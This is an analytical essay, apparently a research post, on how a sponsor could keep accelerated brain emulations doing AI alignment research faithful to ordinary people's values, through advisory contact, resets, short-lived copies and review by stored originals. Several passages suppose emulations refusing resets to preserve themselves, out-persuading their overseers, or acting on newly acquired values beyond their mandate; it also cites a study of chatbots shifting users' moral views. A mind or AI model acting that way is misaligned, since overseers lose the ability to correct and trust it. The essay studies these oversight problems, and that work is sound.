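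Wyeth suggests that friends are close essentially to the extent that they can simulate each other in detail. If he is right, friends who met only once a year might stay fond of each other but simulate each other in less detail over time. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* compares the problem to staying committed to a partner while both people grow, but considers this case harder because the enhanced person grows alone and has to keep caring about people who could no longer be their intellectual partners. The commenter would therefore choose people who have kept promises that required sacrifice when they expected no reward.

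Having fast minds promise to carry out ordinary people's wishes seems the best answer to the worry about manners. A person can keep such a promise without sharing the wishes, as a good lawyer does, provided that contact keeps her informed of what they are. But her sense of what the promise requires could also drift. A sponsor could look for signs of this by comparing what fast minds told ordinary people with what they later decided among themselves.

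### Who would speak for ordinary society

The easiest advisers to recruit would be the sponsor's staff and the researchers' families and friends. They would give the fast minds personal reasons to stay loyal, but would mostly share the outlook of one profession or country. Because values differ so much between countries, fast minds that grew closer to one group of advisers could move away from most of humanity.

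Choosing advisers by lot would help. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 people selected to resemble the population, considered abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. At the end, 64 per cent of members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The two questions differed, but the panel had come close to the public's eventual view.

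The assembly needed five months, though, and a mind at s = 1,000 would have lived through four centuries in that time. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), which lists ways that raising human intelligence could increase the danger from AI, argues that changes in values depend less on new ideas than on time, because people have to notice conflicts between their stated and actual values and decide what they care about. Ordinary society might take months to form an opinion on a question that only fast minds have faced. Fast minds could leave most of these questions open and bring them back with their other results. If they needed an answer to continue, the whole team could slow down to wait, but it would lose most of the benefit of its speed.

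Advisers would also have to understand the questions. If a researcher has one hour to explain a year's work, she decides which parts the adviser hears. Permanent advisers would learn the background, but after months of daily meetings they might come to think like the researchers. New advisers would be more representative but easier to mislead. A sponsor could use both, asking the permanent advisers to write the briefings and a new panel to answer the questions.

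### When the influence runs the other way

Contact could reduce the gap by moving ordinary people's values toward those of fast minds, which is the opposite of its purpose. At s = 1,000, a fast mind would have a subjective year to prepare for each meeting in the nine hours its ordinary-speed adviser had to prepare and sleep. Even during the conversation, the fast mind's colleagues who stayed fast would have hours to work out a reply to each sentence. Fast minds could therefore win most arguments without being dishonest.

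*HIA and X-risk part 2* describes similar dangers from people with greatly enhanced intelligence. They could become a close community whose members made the same mistakes and checked one another less. Society might trust them too much, and they might be "especially able to incorrectly persuade society" to let them pursue dangerous AI research. Other people could lose faith in their own influence and give up values they no longer saw a way to act on. The post lists these as possibilities to investigate, and its author doesn't believe all of them. Speed alone would give a fast mind less of an advantage than greater intelligence would, but having more time to prepare is a large advantage in any debate.

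A sponsor who measured only the gap between the team of fast minds and its advisers could mistake the advisers' drift toward the team for success. Suppose the two groups start 30 points apart on some question and end 15 points apart. If the team moved 5 points and the advisers moved 10, contact has mostly shifted the advisers toward the team's view. To detect this, the sponsor would need to compare both groups with a second panel, chosen in the same way as the advisers, that had no contact with either group.

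Advisers will sometimes be right to change their minds, since the sponsor wants to learn from the researchers and some of their arguments will be good. The advisers could keep their new opinions but have no power to approve the team's recommendations. That decision could go to people who had read the arguments on both sides and had plenty of calendar time to think. Several teams, kept apart from one another, could write the case against the recommendations, with as much time to prepare as the supporters had.

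Hanson would object to strict controls of any kind. On Overcoming Bias, he warns that humans who effectively enslaved digital minds out of fear might suffer for it once those minds broke free. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, likewise hold that developers must avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Required meetings are far milder than slavery, especially for volunteers who agreed to them before the scan. But that agreement might be centuries old in subjective time, and a researcher who attended only because she had to would be hard to influence.

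## Resets, short-lived copies and comparison with stored originals

A copy of a researcher saved on the first day of the project could later talk to the accelerated team at full speed, which ordinary people could not do. After a calendar year, the copy would be only a year out of date about the outside world, while its colleagues might have lived for a thousand subjective years. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save copies of themselves every five subjective minutes. A sponsor could replace minds that had changed with such copies, or ask the copies to judge what those minds had decided.

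### Perfect storage and changing values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible for an institution to pursue the same values for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

Storing the values is the easy part. If three computers hold the same bit of data, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting it, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a trillion. Extra copies lower the risk further, and keeping them in different places protects against fires and earthquakes. A stored mind would also preserve more than a text such as the Bible does, because an institution could wake it and ask about a dilemma that a new technology has created, whereas the people who wrote the Bible can no longer be asked.

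Error correction ensures that a computer processes its data correctly, but correct processing can still change a mind. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, which learning alters. A researcher could therefore end up with different values after reading a book, even if the computer made no errors.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend giving little power to minds that have been learning for a long time. An institution could frequently reset minds whose tasks need little background. Where a task needs long experience, copies with less experience could check the work and keep testing the worker's loyalty. Several minds could do the same task independently, so that a majority vote would cancel out random drift. Before relying on a new system, the institution would have trusted systems test it. Reading whatever had changed a mind might also change its testers,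 but if even a few noticed, the institution could reset every mind involved. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

Finnveden and colleagues are writing about AI designed for stability, which they expect to arrive before brain emulation. Emulations would be harder to keep stable, because humans show "many unnecessary forms of value-drift". Some of this drift, such as the effect of hunger on people's values, probably helped our ancestors. Copies of one person might also come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that engineers might modify emulations to drift less, or that strong institutional control might compensate for the instability.

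The most effective controls would also do the most damage to a research team's work. An emulation could do its work without ever going hungry, but it would be a poor researcher if it resisted new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues say that, as a last resort, a very cautious institution could keep its minds away from troublesome ideas or even halt progress in philosophy, but a sponsor who wanted new thinking about how AI should behave could hardly do that.

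### Copies that last an hour or a day

Hanson's spurs, temporary copies that end or retire by the close of a working day, would have little time to drift. Many of their tasks would take about a subjective hour. In the earlier model, a mind's values typically move one point in a year, and they would move about a twentieth of a point in a day. The drawback is the lost chance to learn from each task.

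Shulman also sees running a fresh copy for each short task as a way of "preventing ideological drift", a phrase quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs*. The operator would first put copies of the saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe its software directly. Testing one saved state thoroughly is much easier than monitoring a thousand minds that are all changing. But any fault the tests missed would be in every copy.

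Neither scheme provides a way to solve a problem that takes longer than a day. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has looked for ways to build long deliberation out of short episodes of human thought. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he had earlier tried to define an AI's goal through the conclusions of a hypothetical person with a powerful computer to help her. He did not consider this adequate. If she deliberated for long enough, her values could also drift like those of any other isolated mind.

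In 2016 he described a different arrangement called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A man called Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. If each copy lives for one day and asks ten questions, and the chain stops six levels below the first Hugh, about 1.1 million copies contribute some 3,000 years of thought. If all the copies on a level worked at once, the answer would take about a subjective week, or ten calendar minutes at s = 1,000.

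Christiano aimed to train AI rather than run emulations. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes explains how iterated amplification would approximate such a tree. Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. They then train a second model to imitate a team in which that person divides up a larger problem and passes the parts to the first model. Repeating this should eventually produce one model that does the work of the entire tree. Someone who already had emulations could skip the imitation and run the copies directly.

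The tree prevents drift within any one life, but a copy near the bottom could still find a persuasive bad argument, which the copy above may accept and pass on. All the copies also share Hugh's blind spots. Christiano was unsure that the answers would still reflect Hugh's judgement. He thought a more guarded Hugh would be safer but would get less done.

It is also uncertain how many problems people can divide up this way. *Solving math problems by relay* tested a simpler version, in which people took turns working on math puzzles for about ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. One participant recalled a puzzle about prime numbers that clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that part in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Research on a new subject rarely divides so neatly, because most of the work is often finding out what the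 parts are.

### What notes pass on

Suppose a project needs ten subjective years of expertise, but the sponsor resets every researcher to the same saved state every six months. Each researcher must then learn most of that expertise from predecessors' notes. If the notes take a year to read, the researcher will be reset halfway through them. To leave half of each six-month shift for new work, the notes would have to cover forty months of experience in each month of reading.

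A simple calculation shows how much the notes must carry. Assume that each researcher recovers a share r of the previous one's expertise and then adds half a year of their own. Expertise levels off when the amount lost at each reset equals the half-year gained, so

expertise = 0.5 / (1 − r) years

Ten years of expertise therefore requires notes that pass on 95 per cent of what the last researcher knew. If the notes pass on changes in values just as well, the earlier model's rates give the results in the table. Those rates are a random change of one point a year and a steady change of a tenth of a point a year.

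| Share that notes pass on | Expertise | Steady change in values | Typical random change in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 0.05 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 1 year | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 90% | 5 years | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 95% | 10 years | 1 point | 2.3 points |
| 99% | 50 years | 5 points | 5 points |
| All, after 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 points | 32 points |

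A researcher who worked for ten years without a reset would show the same one point of steady change and about three points of random change, so resets with notes this good would achieve very little on a ten-year project. They would be far more useful over a thousand subjective years, because they would keep the change at roughly the level of a ten-year career, however fast the minds ran.

The sponsor could do better with notes that carried knowledge more fully than values. If the notes passed on 95 per cent of the expertise but only half of any change in values, the team could keep ten years of expertise with only 0.1 points of steady change and 0.8 of random change. Proofs, programs and measurements suit such notes because a reader can check them without trusting the writer. Advice about which questions matter or which risks are acceptable is much harder to separate from values. Research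 on AI alignment involves a lot of such advice, so resets would probably protect a team of mathematicians better than a team of alignment researchers. Whoever condensed the notes would also influence every later researcher by choosing what to leave out.

Some expertise, such as surgery, can't be fully captured in notes. Hanson expects emulations to train one copy and then make many copies of the result, which avoids the problem. A sponsor could let one researcher study for ten years, test her values, and use her as the new saved state for short-lived workers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a similar approach for research and engineering. Experiments would identify the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the skill. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would then have to approve every new insight or design.

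With twenty trainees, the sponsor could choose the one whose values had moved least. In the one-dimensional model, that trainee would typically end up within a quarter of a point of where she started. Real values have many dimensions, so no trainee would stay that close on all of them, and the one chosen might just be the best at passing the test. The sponsor would also have to repeat the process whenever the field moved beyond what the chosen trainee had learned.

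### Asking the original

A sponsor could leave the experienced researchers running and use stored originals as judges. The sponsor would wake a copy saved on the first day, show it a decision its older self had made, and ask whether it approved. Even a subjective week of questions would hardly delay the project. The copy would have the values the sponsor originally chose, though these would be one person's values and not the public's.

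The two copies could discuss confidential material inside what Hanson calls a "safe", a sealed computer that holds two spurs and outputs only a single yes-or-no bit. The older researcher's spur could tell the original's spur everything, including dangerous technical details, and the original would learn only whether its own copy had been convinced. Hanson presents this as a way to show someone that they would agree with you if they knew what you know.

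But if an early copy agrees with a decision after a private briefing, that could mean that the decision was good or that the briefing changed the copy. The copy has to learn about the past three centuries to understand the decision, and it may pick up the later mind's values along with the facts. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell drift from a proper response to new information.

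They suggest several checks. The clearest case is a later mind whose wishes contradict what the original said it wanted. In less obvious cases, another system could search for an accurate summary of the later mind's decision that would make the original reject it, so that the later mind doesn't control the whole briefing. Finnveden and colleagues warn that even an accurate summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. Someone who had never heard of surgery would be horrified to learn that a doctor had cut open a child's chest. The judge would therefore need a high threshold for objecting, and might let some real betrayals through.

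The institution could also wake many copies and give each the same evidence in a different order. If the order changed their verdicts, the verdicts would depend on something the copies themselves would consider irrelevant. A majority vote would reduce the effect of mistakes that the copies make independently. If each of eleven copies had a 20 per cent chance of such a mistake, the majority would be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. But if the briefing contained a falsehood that the original was prone to believe, all eleven could make the same mistake.

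Copies saved at intermediate dates would understand more than the first copy. The copy from year 290 could assess the researcher at year 300, the copy from year 280 could assess the one from 290, and so on back to the beginning. But each copy may approve a small change even though the total is large. If every copy objected only to changes of more than five points, about 90% of ten-year changes in the earlier model would pass, yet the typical total over three centuries would be 17 points. A sponsor would still need the first copy's opinion, at least on questions simple enough for it to understand.

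Comparison with a stored original would probably work best for broad prohibitions, because the original could recognise a plan to deceive the public or seize power without mastering the science behind it. The original would be much less useful for judging whether a new theory of AI alignment correctly captured what people want, which may be the question the sponsor most needs answered.

### Ending or rewinding a person

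All these methods create people and then stop running them, and resets also erase whatever those people have learned about ethics. Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, although it might be possible to design AI systems that these practices would not harm.

Bradley and Saad develop the objection through Emma, an imaginary emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers erase her memory when she makes choices they dislike and return her to earlier states in which she worked better. For many office tasks, she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. She also hands parts of problems to copies who exist only long enough to solve them. Bradley and Saad argue that people may survive some kinds of memory erasure, but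 that deleting a whole copy destroys a distinct person and seriously wrongs her unless there is a special justification. They think the risk would need justifying even if there were only a 1 per cent chance that Emma's interests mattered as much as a human's.

Emma's makers could plead self-defence, since an emulation with bad values might be dangerous. Bradley and Saad compare this plea to defending the assassination of innocent scientists because they might misuse their abilities. The makers also created the danger themselves. The fear that an even worse company would otherwise build emulations first would not justify their actions either, because if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they feared. Giving Emma a pleasant life might make up for some harm to her, but it could not compensate a different copy who had already been deleted.

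Consent is a more promising reply for a team of volunteers. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could consent, because her makers deceive her and shape the attitudes that would lead her to agree. A researcher who understood the plan before her scan would not have this problem, and her emulation would remember agreeing. But the emulation might change its mind after six months of new friendships and half-finished work. If emulations could refuse the reset, those that had changed most might be the first to do so, as with required contact. If they couldn't, the sponsor would be enforcing an old promise against someone who now wanted to live.

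How bad the reset would be depends partly on whether the researcher loses her life or only some memories. For software, rewinding a mind and ending it to start an earlier copy are the same operation, so describing the reset one way or the other doesn't settle which she loses. Losing an hour seems close to forgetting, while losing ten years seems much closer to death. Hanson says it isn't clear whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies become more different. Shorter intervals between resets make each one easier to accept but require many more of them.

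A sponsor could pause the researchers and store them instead of deleting them. Bradley and Saad object that backups create more people who are owed a future, and ask what would prevent their eventual destruction. This is a serious difficulty because a hundred researchers reset every six subjective months would leave 200,000 stored people after one calendar year at s = 1,000. At the 2026 memo's estimate of $350 million a year for each emulation, running them all would cost $70 trillion a year. Storage would be far cheaper, but a promise to wake them one day would mean little unless computing became much cheaper. The sponsor could reset researchers less often to store fewer people, but this would allow more drift.

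## Whether changed values are a betrayal or moral progress

A sponsor who resets researchers because their values have changed treats the change as damage. The researchers may believe they have learned something about right and wrong, and they may be correct. Even then, it is unclear whether they are entitled to act on it, because other people gave them their power for a purpose.

### What a representative owes

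The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes an old dispute over whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows constituents' expressed wishes, or a trustee, who follows their own understanding of what is best. The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 after the city's voters had elected him to Parliament. Burke told them that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". He thought it made no sense for one group to deliberate and another to decide, when those deciding might be three hundred miles from the arguments.

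An accelerated researcher could say the same with more force, since centuries of argument would separate her from her principals. But Burke accepted limits that she might not. He said a representative should stay in the closest communication with constituents and always put their interest before his own. Bristol's voters could also vote him out. According to the editor's notes to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he acted against their wishes often enough that he had no hope of winning in 1780 and withdrew from the poll. If a researcher at s = 1,000 also served six calendar years before an election, she would have acted for six thousand subjective years before her voters could remove her.

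In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin points out that Burke regarded interests as objective and impersonal. On that view, a wise trustee can find out what is good for people without asking them. This is fairly plausible for a question about trade, but less so for how much risk humanity should accept from AI, because that answer depends partly on what people care about. If the researcher's own values have changed, her idea of what is good for them has probably changed too.

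Pitkin also denies that a representative must act as the principal would. A man who is bad with numbers would give up in horror at a financial conference, but a friend attending in his place would serve him badly by doing the same. Pitkin would let representatives act independently but judge them by the reasons they give for disobeying. A researcher whose values have changed could meet this standard only if her principals could understand her reasons.

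Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century, a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it, but she may feel that the man she made the promise to is gone and that nobody can release her from it.

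Parfit suggests that a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. If so, it is more plausible that a promise stops binding the person who made it once those connections have become very weak. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the young man in Parfit's example cannot bind his later self, he had no right to sign away that self's inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years would have changed the wife as well, so her promise may also have lapsed.

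The researcher would live for centuries while her sponsor aged only months, so Beck's point about the wife would hardly apply. His point about the inheritance would matter if the sponsor tried to control how the later researcher lived. But her authority to act for other people is not an inheritance. If she is still the person who took the job, only her principals can release her from its terms, and if she has become someone else, nobody has given that person the job. Either way, she may not use their authority for aims she acquired later.

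This is a strong argument, and it holds even if her new values are better. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. A system can improve outcomes and still lack legitimacy. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even a correct decision by a superintelligent AI would lack legitimacy if people had no recognised way to challenge it. The same reasoning applies to a human mind that governs without permission. It gives the researcher a reason not to impose her new values, but no reason to abandon them.

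### Hanson's case for acceptance

Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that we should let digital minds change in "styles and degrees roughly similar to what bio-humans would have done" without them, even if digital minds get there sooner.

Hanson writes in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that human cultures are very flexible and that for 100,000 years their rates of change have roughly followed those of technology and the economy. He expects these rates to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. People's descendants would then soon have very different values even if nobody built a digital mind, so having values unlike ours is not a fault specific to digital minds.

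He thinks speed doesn't affect the argument, because the calendar is an arbitrary measure. He has suggested that people who care less about the distant future should measure distance by how much the world has changed, not by the number of years. A mind that has lived a thousand years since last January would then be as remote as a person born a thousand years from now, and living people would have no more right to control one than the other.

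In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts to care for one's descendants, even very different ones. He counts culture as part of what people pass on, and expects AIs to inherit such things as laughter, friendship, music and law. Emulations would start with far more of this inheritance, since each begins as a copy of a person.

The argument exposes an inconsistency. Someone who would accept the moral opinions humanity reached by the year 3000 at its ordinary pace has to explain what is wrong with the same opinions if accelerated minds reach them next year.

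One explanation is that different people would have to live with the changed values. In ordinary history, people who would have hated the customs of the distant future die before it arrives, and those who live under those customs grew up with them. A woman of forty who lives to eighty normally experiences forty more years of cultural change, but if minds running at 1,000 times human speed shape her world, she could face the results of 40,000 years of it. Hanson concedes that changed descendants may overlap with the living, conflict with them and have more power, and that a peaceful retirement for older minds is far from assured if a decade brings as much change as a thousand years do now.

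Ordinary people also take part in slow change when they argue with their children, join or leave churches, and vote. At s = 1,000 they would miss almost the whole process. Its "style", which matters by Hanson's own standard, would therefore differ from that of human history even if its extent did not. The extent is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what humanity would have come to value over the next thousand years without digital minds.

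The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that being glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values doesn't show that ours are better, since beings with terrible values would be just as glad that nobody had prevented theirs. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would have welcomed our values after hearing the arguments for them. If Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong, its abolition served his deeper aims too. But Hanson doubts that reasoning caused most past changes in values, so he cannot easily offer this reassurance. The appeal to natural selection doesn't help, since selection also favoured many instincts that people now try to restrain.

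The case for accepting changed values is most convincing when fast minds live their own lives in their own community. A daughter is free to leave her parents' religion, and they should probably accept her choice. But if she also manages their savings, she has no right to give that money to her new church.

### Whether longer reflection corrects mistakes

People who expect moral progress can point to slavery, which few people condemned three centuries ago. British opponents of the slave trade formed a national society in 1787, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. A mind at s = 1,000 would live through those 46 years in 17 calendar days. If a practice accepted today is equally bad, and a team of fast minds could discover this in a few weeks, resetting the team for its strange opinions would be a terrible mistake.

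It is hard to call a change progress without assuming that one's own side is right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggests judging the process of change instead of its result. If people changed a norm because they learned something, that is a reason to think the new norm is better. She says people can learn by reducing bias and by trying out different ways of living.

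Anderson (2015) finds that traditional philosophical arguments against slavery, including the Golden Rule, largely failed to overcome biases rooted in racism and social inequality. Practical trials mattered more. After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour meant. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that the freed people's disputes over its terms were critical to how society came to understand freedom, and that systematic biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can take part. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams similarly treats social movements as sources of moral inquiry, according to Columbia News' *The Power of Social Movements in Effecting Change*.

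If this is right, a thousand years of isolated thought would produce much less than a thousand years' worth of moral progress. A fast team would have unlimited time for argument but almost no contact with the people its conclusions affect. By testing new rules among its own members at full speed, it might learn a lot about how copies of one person should treat each other, but it could not speed up a trial involving ordinary people. A new way of raising children takes about twenty years to judge, so at s = 1,000 the team would wait 20,000 subjective years for the result.

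How safe the team feels would matter too. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when they feel safe, and withdraw it when they see outsiders as a threat. A well-funded team with a secure future might therefore become more generous towards ordinary people, while one that expected deletion might become less generous.

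### Carlsmith on idealized values

The researchers might claim to hold the values that their principals would hold if the principals had thought for as long. This claim draws on a popular philosophical view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of that person would value, such as a version that has full information or makes no errors of reasoning. Carlsmith had regarded something like this view as his best guess about ethics, but in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021), he explains why it cannot give any one idealized self clear authority.

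Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It says this is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't understand the appeal in his present state. He would prefer a world of happy puppies. The larger mind calls that a grave mistake, and he would agree if he went through the process that produced that mind. But he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed, so his later agreement doesn't show whether he has made moral progress or been brainwashed.

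Carlsmith sees no neutral way to specify a better process. The outcome may depend on the order in which a person reads certain books, and it is unclear whether an ideal process would include reading a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. If the process is chosen according to the person's present preferences, those preferences may conflict or be mistaken. Using their idealized preferences instead would be circular, since the process is supposed to define them. Extra checking doesn't settle the choice either. Carlsmith considers letting ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, with another ten approving every step, and asks why he should stop at ten copies or a thousand years.

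That last example is close to the proposal for accelerated researchers. Even with perfect emulations and no outside pressure, two teams from the same starting point could reach different conclusions, each sincerely believing its own were wiser. Carlsmith would treat such minds as advisers, whom he trusts less as they become harder to understand. One reader of the essay added that people who are unsure of their values have the most to gain from deferring to such a process, while those with firm convictions could lose something they care about.

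Carlsmith accepts that many idealized selves might agree on some things, such as that torturing cats is bad. His argument is therefore compatible with learning from fast minds, but it undermines the claim that fast minds are entitled to overrule their principals because they are what the principals would have become.

### Las Casas and his principals

Outsiders might still be able to tell improvement from drift by asking how the change came about and whom it benefits. Two historical cases can help show how well these tests work. The Jesuits in China came to accept ceremonies that Rome condemned, and Bartolomé de las Casas turned against the colonial system he had made his living from.

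Las Casas went to the Caribbean in 1502 and held a grant of Indigenous people who had to work for him. In 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told settlers in Santo Domingo that their cruelty put them in mortal sin. Las Casas, by then a priest or soon to become one, kept his workers for about three more years and witnessed a massacre during the conquest of Cuba. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he read a biblical passage that condemns offerings taken from the poor, and he gave up his workers. The Crown named him protector of the Indians in 1516, and he spent most of the next fifty years arguing against conquest and forced labour.

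### Explaining the change to the principals

A representative who has learned something should usually be able to teach it, as Las Casas could. He appealed to the Bible, to theology that the king's advisers accepted, and to what he had seen. In 1542 Charles V issued the New Laws, which banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and would have ended each labour grant when its holder died. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and the Crown withdrew the rule on inheritance. Las Casas had persuaded his principal, the king, but not the colonists who profited from the grants. The king also had his own reason to agree, because the grants were creating a colonial aristocracy that he could not easily control.

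The Jesuits had more trouble because Rome could not check their account of the ceremonies. If their account was right, this test gave the wrong answer for more than two centuries.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot steered one group towards stricter moral judgements and another towards more lenient ones, with a third group as a control. The short conversations produced lasting changes. If the same method can move people either way, their agreement is little evidence of which way is right.

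A sponsor could check for this by having equally skilled fast minds argue for opposite conclusions to two similar panels of ordinary people. If both panels moved equally far towards the conclusion they heard, the shift would reflect skill at persuasion. A larger move towards one conclusion would be better evidence for it, although, as Carlsmith's imaginary novel suggests, some bad ideas may persuade people because of their content.

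### Reasons, pressure and selection

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. Legitimacy here depends on how a change happened, so people can assess it without first agreeing on whether the new value is good. One plausible criterion is how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. By this criterion, a researcher who comes to care about insects after years of studying them has changed legitimately, while an emulated researcher whose operator edited her to have the same concern has not.

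Many cases fall between these. A researcher may have adopted her colleagues' views without ever choosing to. Still, nobody forced her, and she could have looked for other company, though at s = 1,000 there might be none.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) lists signs of distorted values for reviewing people's conversations with AI. The person may accept a moral view with visible discomfort, adopt the AI's framing wholesale and later reject it, or complain of being "talked into" it. These signs depend on the person having regrets, so reviewers relying on them would miss an accelerated mind whose values had changed completely and who was content.

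Selection for certain values leaves few traces in the individuals who hold them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that she took the pill shouldn't conclude that the belief is false, only that she has no good reason for it. Debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values that natural selection produced, on the grounds that selection doesn't track moral truth. If almost every emulation in a project thinks deletion is harmless, but only because operators stopped copying those who objected, their agreement is no evidence that deletion is harmless.

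Natural selection also shaped the values of ordinary people, so debunking arguments could undermine those values too. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial. A sponsor can use the narrower point about copying decisions without accepting that all human values are unjustified.

Emulations would allow a more direct test than history does of whether arguments or social pressure changed people's values. The sponsor could give some fresh copies only the arguments for a new value, and place others among colleagues who hold it but never discuss the reasons. If only the second group adopted the value, social pressure would be the likely cause.

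The text and the massacre gave Las Casas reasons to change his views, but he was also under pressure, because a Dominican had refused him absolution for holding workers. Most of the settlers around him pushed the other way, though. For the Jesuits, reasons and pressure came from the same Chinese officials, so this test is inconclusive.

### Agreement between separate groups

If isolated teams reach the same new value, chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a good argument would give each team an 80 per cent chance of adopting the value, and random drift would give each a 20 per cent chance. If five teams all adopt it, their agreement is about a thousand times more likely under the good argument than under drift. But the teams might have shared a bias from the start that gave each a 60 per cent chance of adopting the value. Their agreement is then only about four times more likely under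 the good argument than under the bias.

Las Casas had an apparently independent ally in Francisco de Vitoria, a theologian at Salamanca who never went to America. In lectures in 1539, Vitoria argued that the Indigenous peoples had rightfully owned their lands before the Spanish came, and that their paganism gave nobody a right to take those lands. But Vitoria, Montesinos and, from the 1520s, Las Casas were all Dominicans. They shared a theological training, and news from the colonies reached Salamanca through their order. The Franciscan missionary Motolinía, who knew Mexico well, wrote to Charles V in 1555 to denounce Las Casas and his accusations. Teams copied from one set of scans would be even less independent of one another than these three Dominicans were.

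The Dominicans' disagreement counts against the Jesuits here, but only to the extent that both groups saw the same thing.

### Who gains from the change

A new value deserves more suspicion if it suits the people who adopted it. Las Casas gave up a good income and made powerful enemies. The Jesuits' tolerance helped them keep the emperor's favour and win converts, although winning converts was also what their superiors had sent them to do.

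Yet a true moral discovery can benefit the people who make it. Enslaved people who concluded that slavery was wrong stood to gain from that conclusion. If emulations came to believe that deleting them was murder, the belief would serve their interests, and Bradley and Saad's arguments suggest that it might be correct. A sponsor should treat that benefit as a reason to examine the belief more closely, and remember that the sponsor gains from rejecting it.

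It also matters who is harmed when values change. In 1516 Las Casas suggested bringing enslaved Africans to the Caribbean to relieve the Indigenous workers, a proposal he later deeply regretted. He had nothing obvious to gain from it. His views on the treatment of Indigenous people had changed a great deal, but he failed to see the wrong in enslaving Africans, who had no voice in his discussions. A team of fast minds could make the same kind of mistake about everyone outside it.

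Las Casas does better on these tests than the Jesuits, which fits the usual modern judgement that he was right about forced labour. But people today inherited that judgement from one side of the dispute he was part of, so using it to support the tests is partly circular. The tests are most useful for finding bad explanations of a change in values. They can't show that a new value is an improvement, and a sponsor would need months to apply them properly.

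### Persuading people before acting

A middle course is to let fast minds adopt and defend any views they like, but require them to persuade ordinary society before acting on those views. Until then, they keep to the terms their principals set. Pitkin describes a similar position in the debate over delegates, in which a representative has some discretion but must consult constituents before doing anything new or controversial, and then either follow the constituents' wishes or resign. For a fast mind, resigning would mean handing the work to a colleague.

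This respects the argument about authority without assuming the new values are worse. It also gives ordinary people the role in moral change that Anderson considers important. Fast minds would be unusually persuasive, so the sponsor would need strong safeguards. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the stronger the requirements should be for disclosure, chances to contest its influence, and reversibility. The same rule would suit fast minds, with the longest public debate for irreversible changes.

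The rule is hard to apply because a researcher makes thousands of choices about which problems to study and which results to mention, and her values affect all of them. Ordinary people could not approve each choice, but they could reasonably insist on approving the main results, such as a design for an AI system or advice that governments will rely on.

Burke would object that the rule separates deliberation from decision, which he thought absurd. Hanson would expect the public to refuse too often. He believes that if people had fully understood past changes in advance, they would have voted against most of them, and he gives the rejection of nuclear energy as an example. The rule could therefore block real progress for a long time. But fast minds would have to persuade only a society as a whole, not every member, and societies have ended slavery and given women the vote after public arguments.

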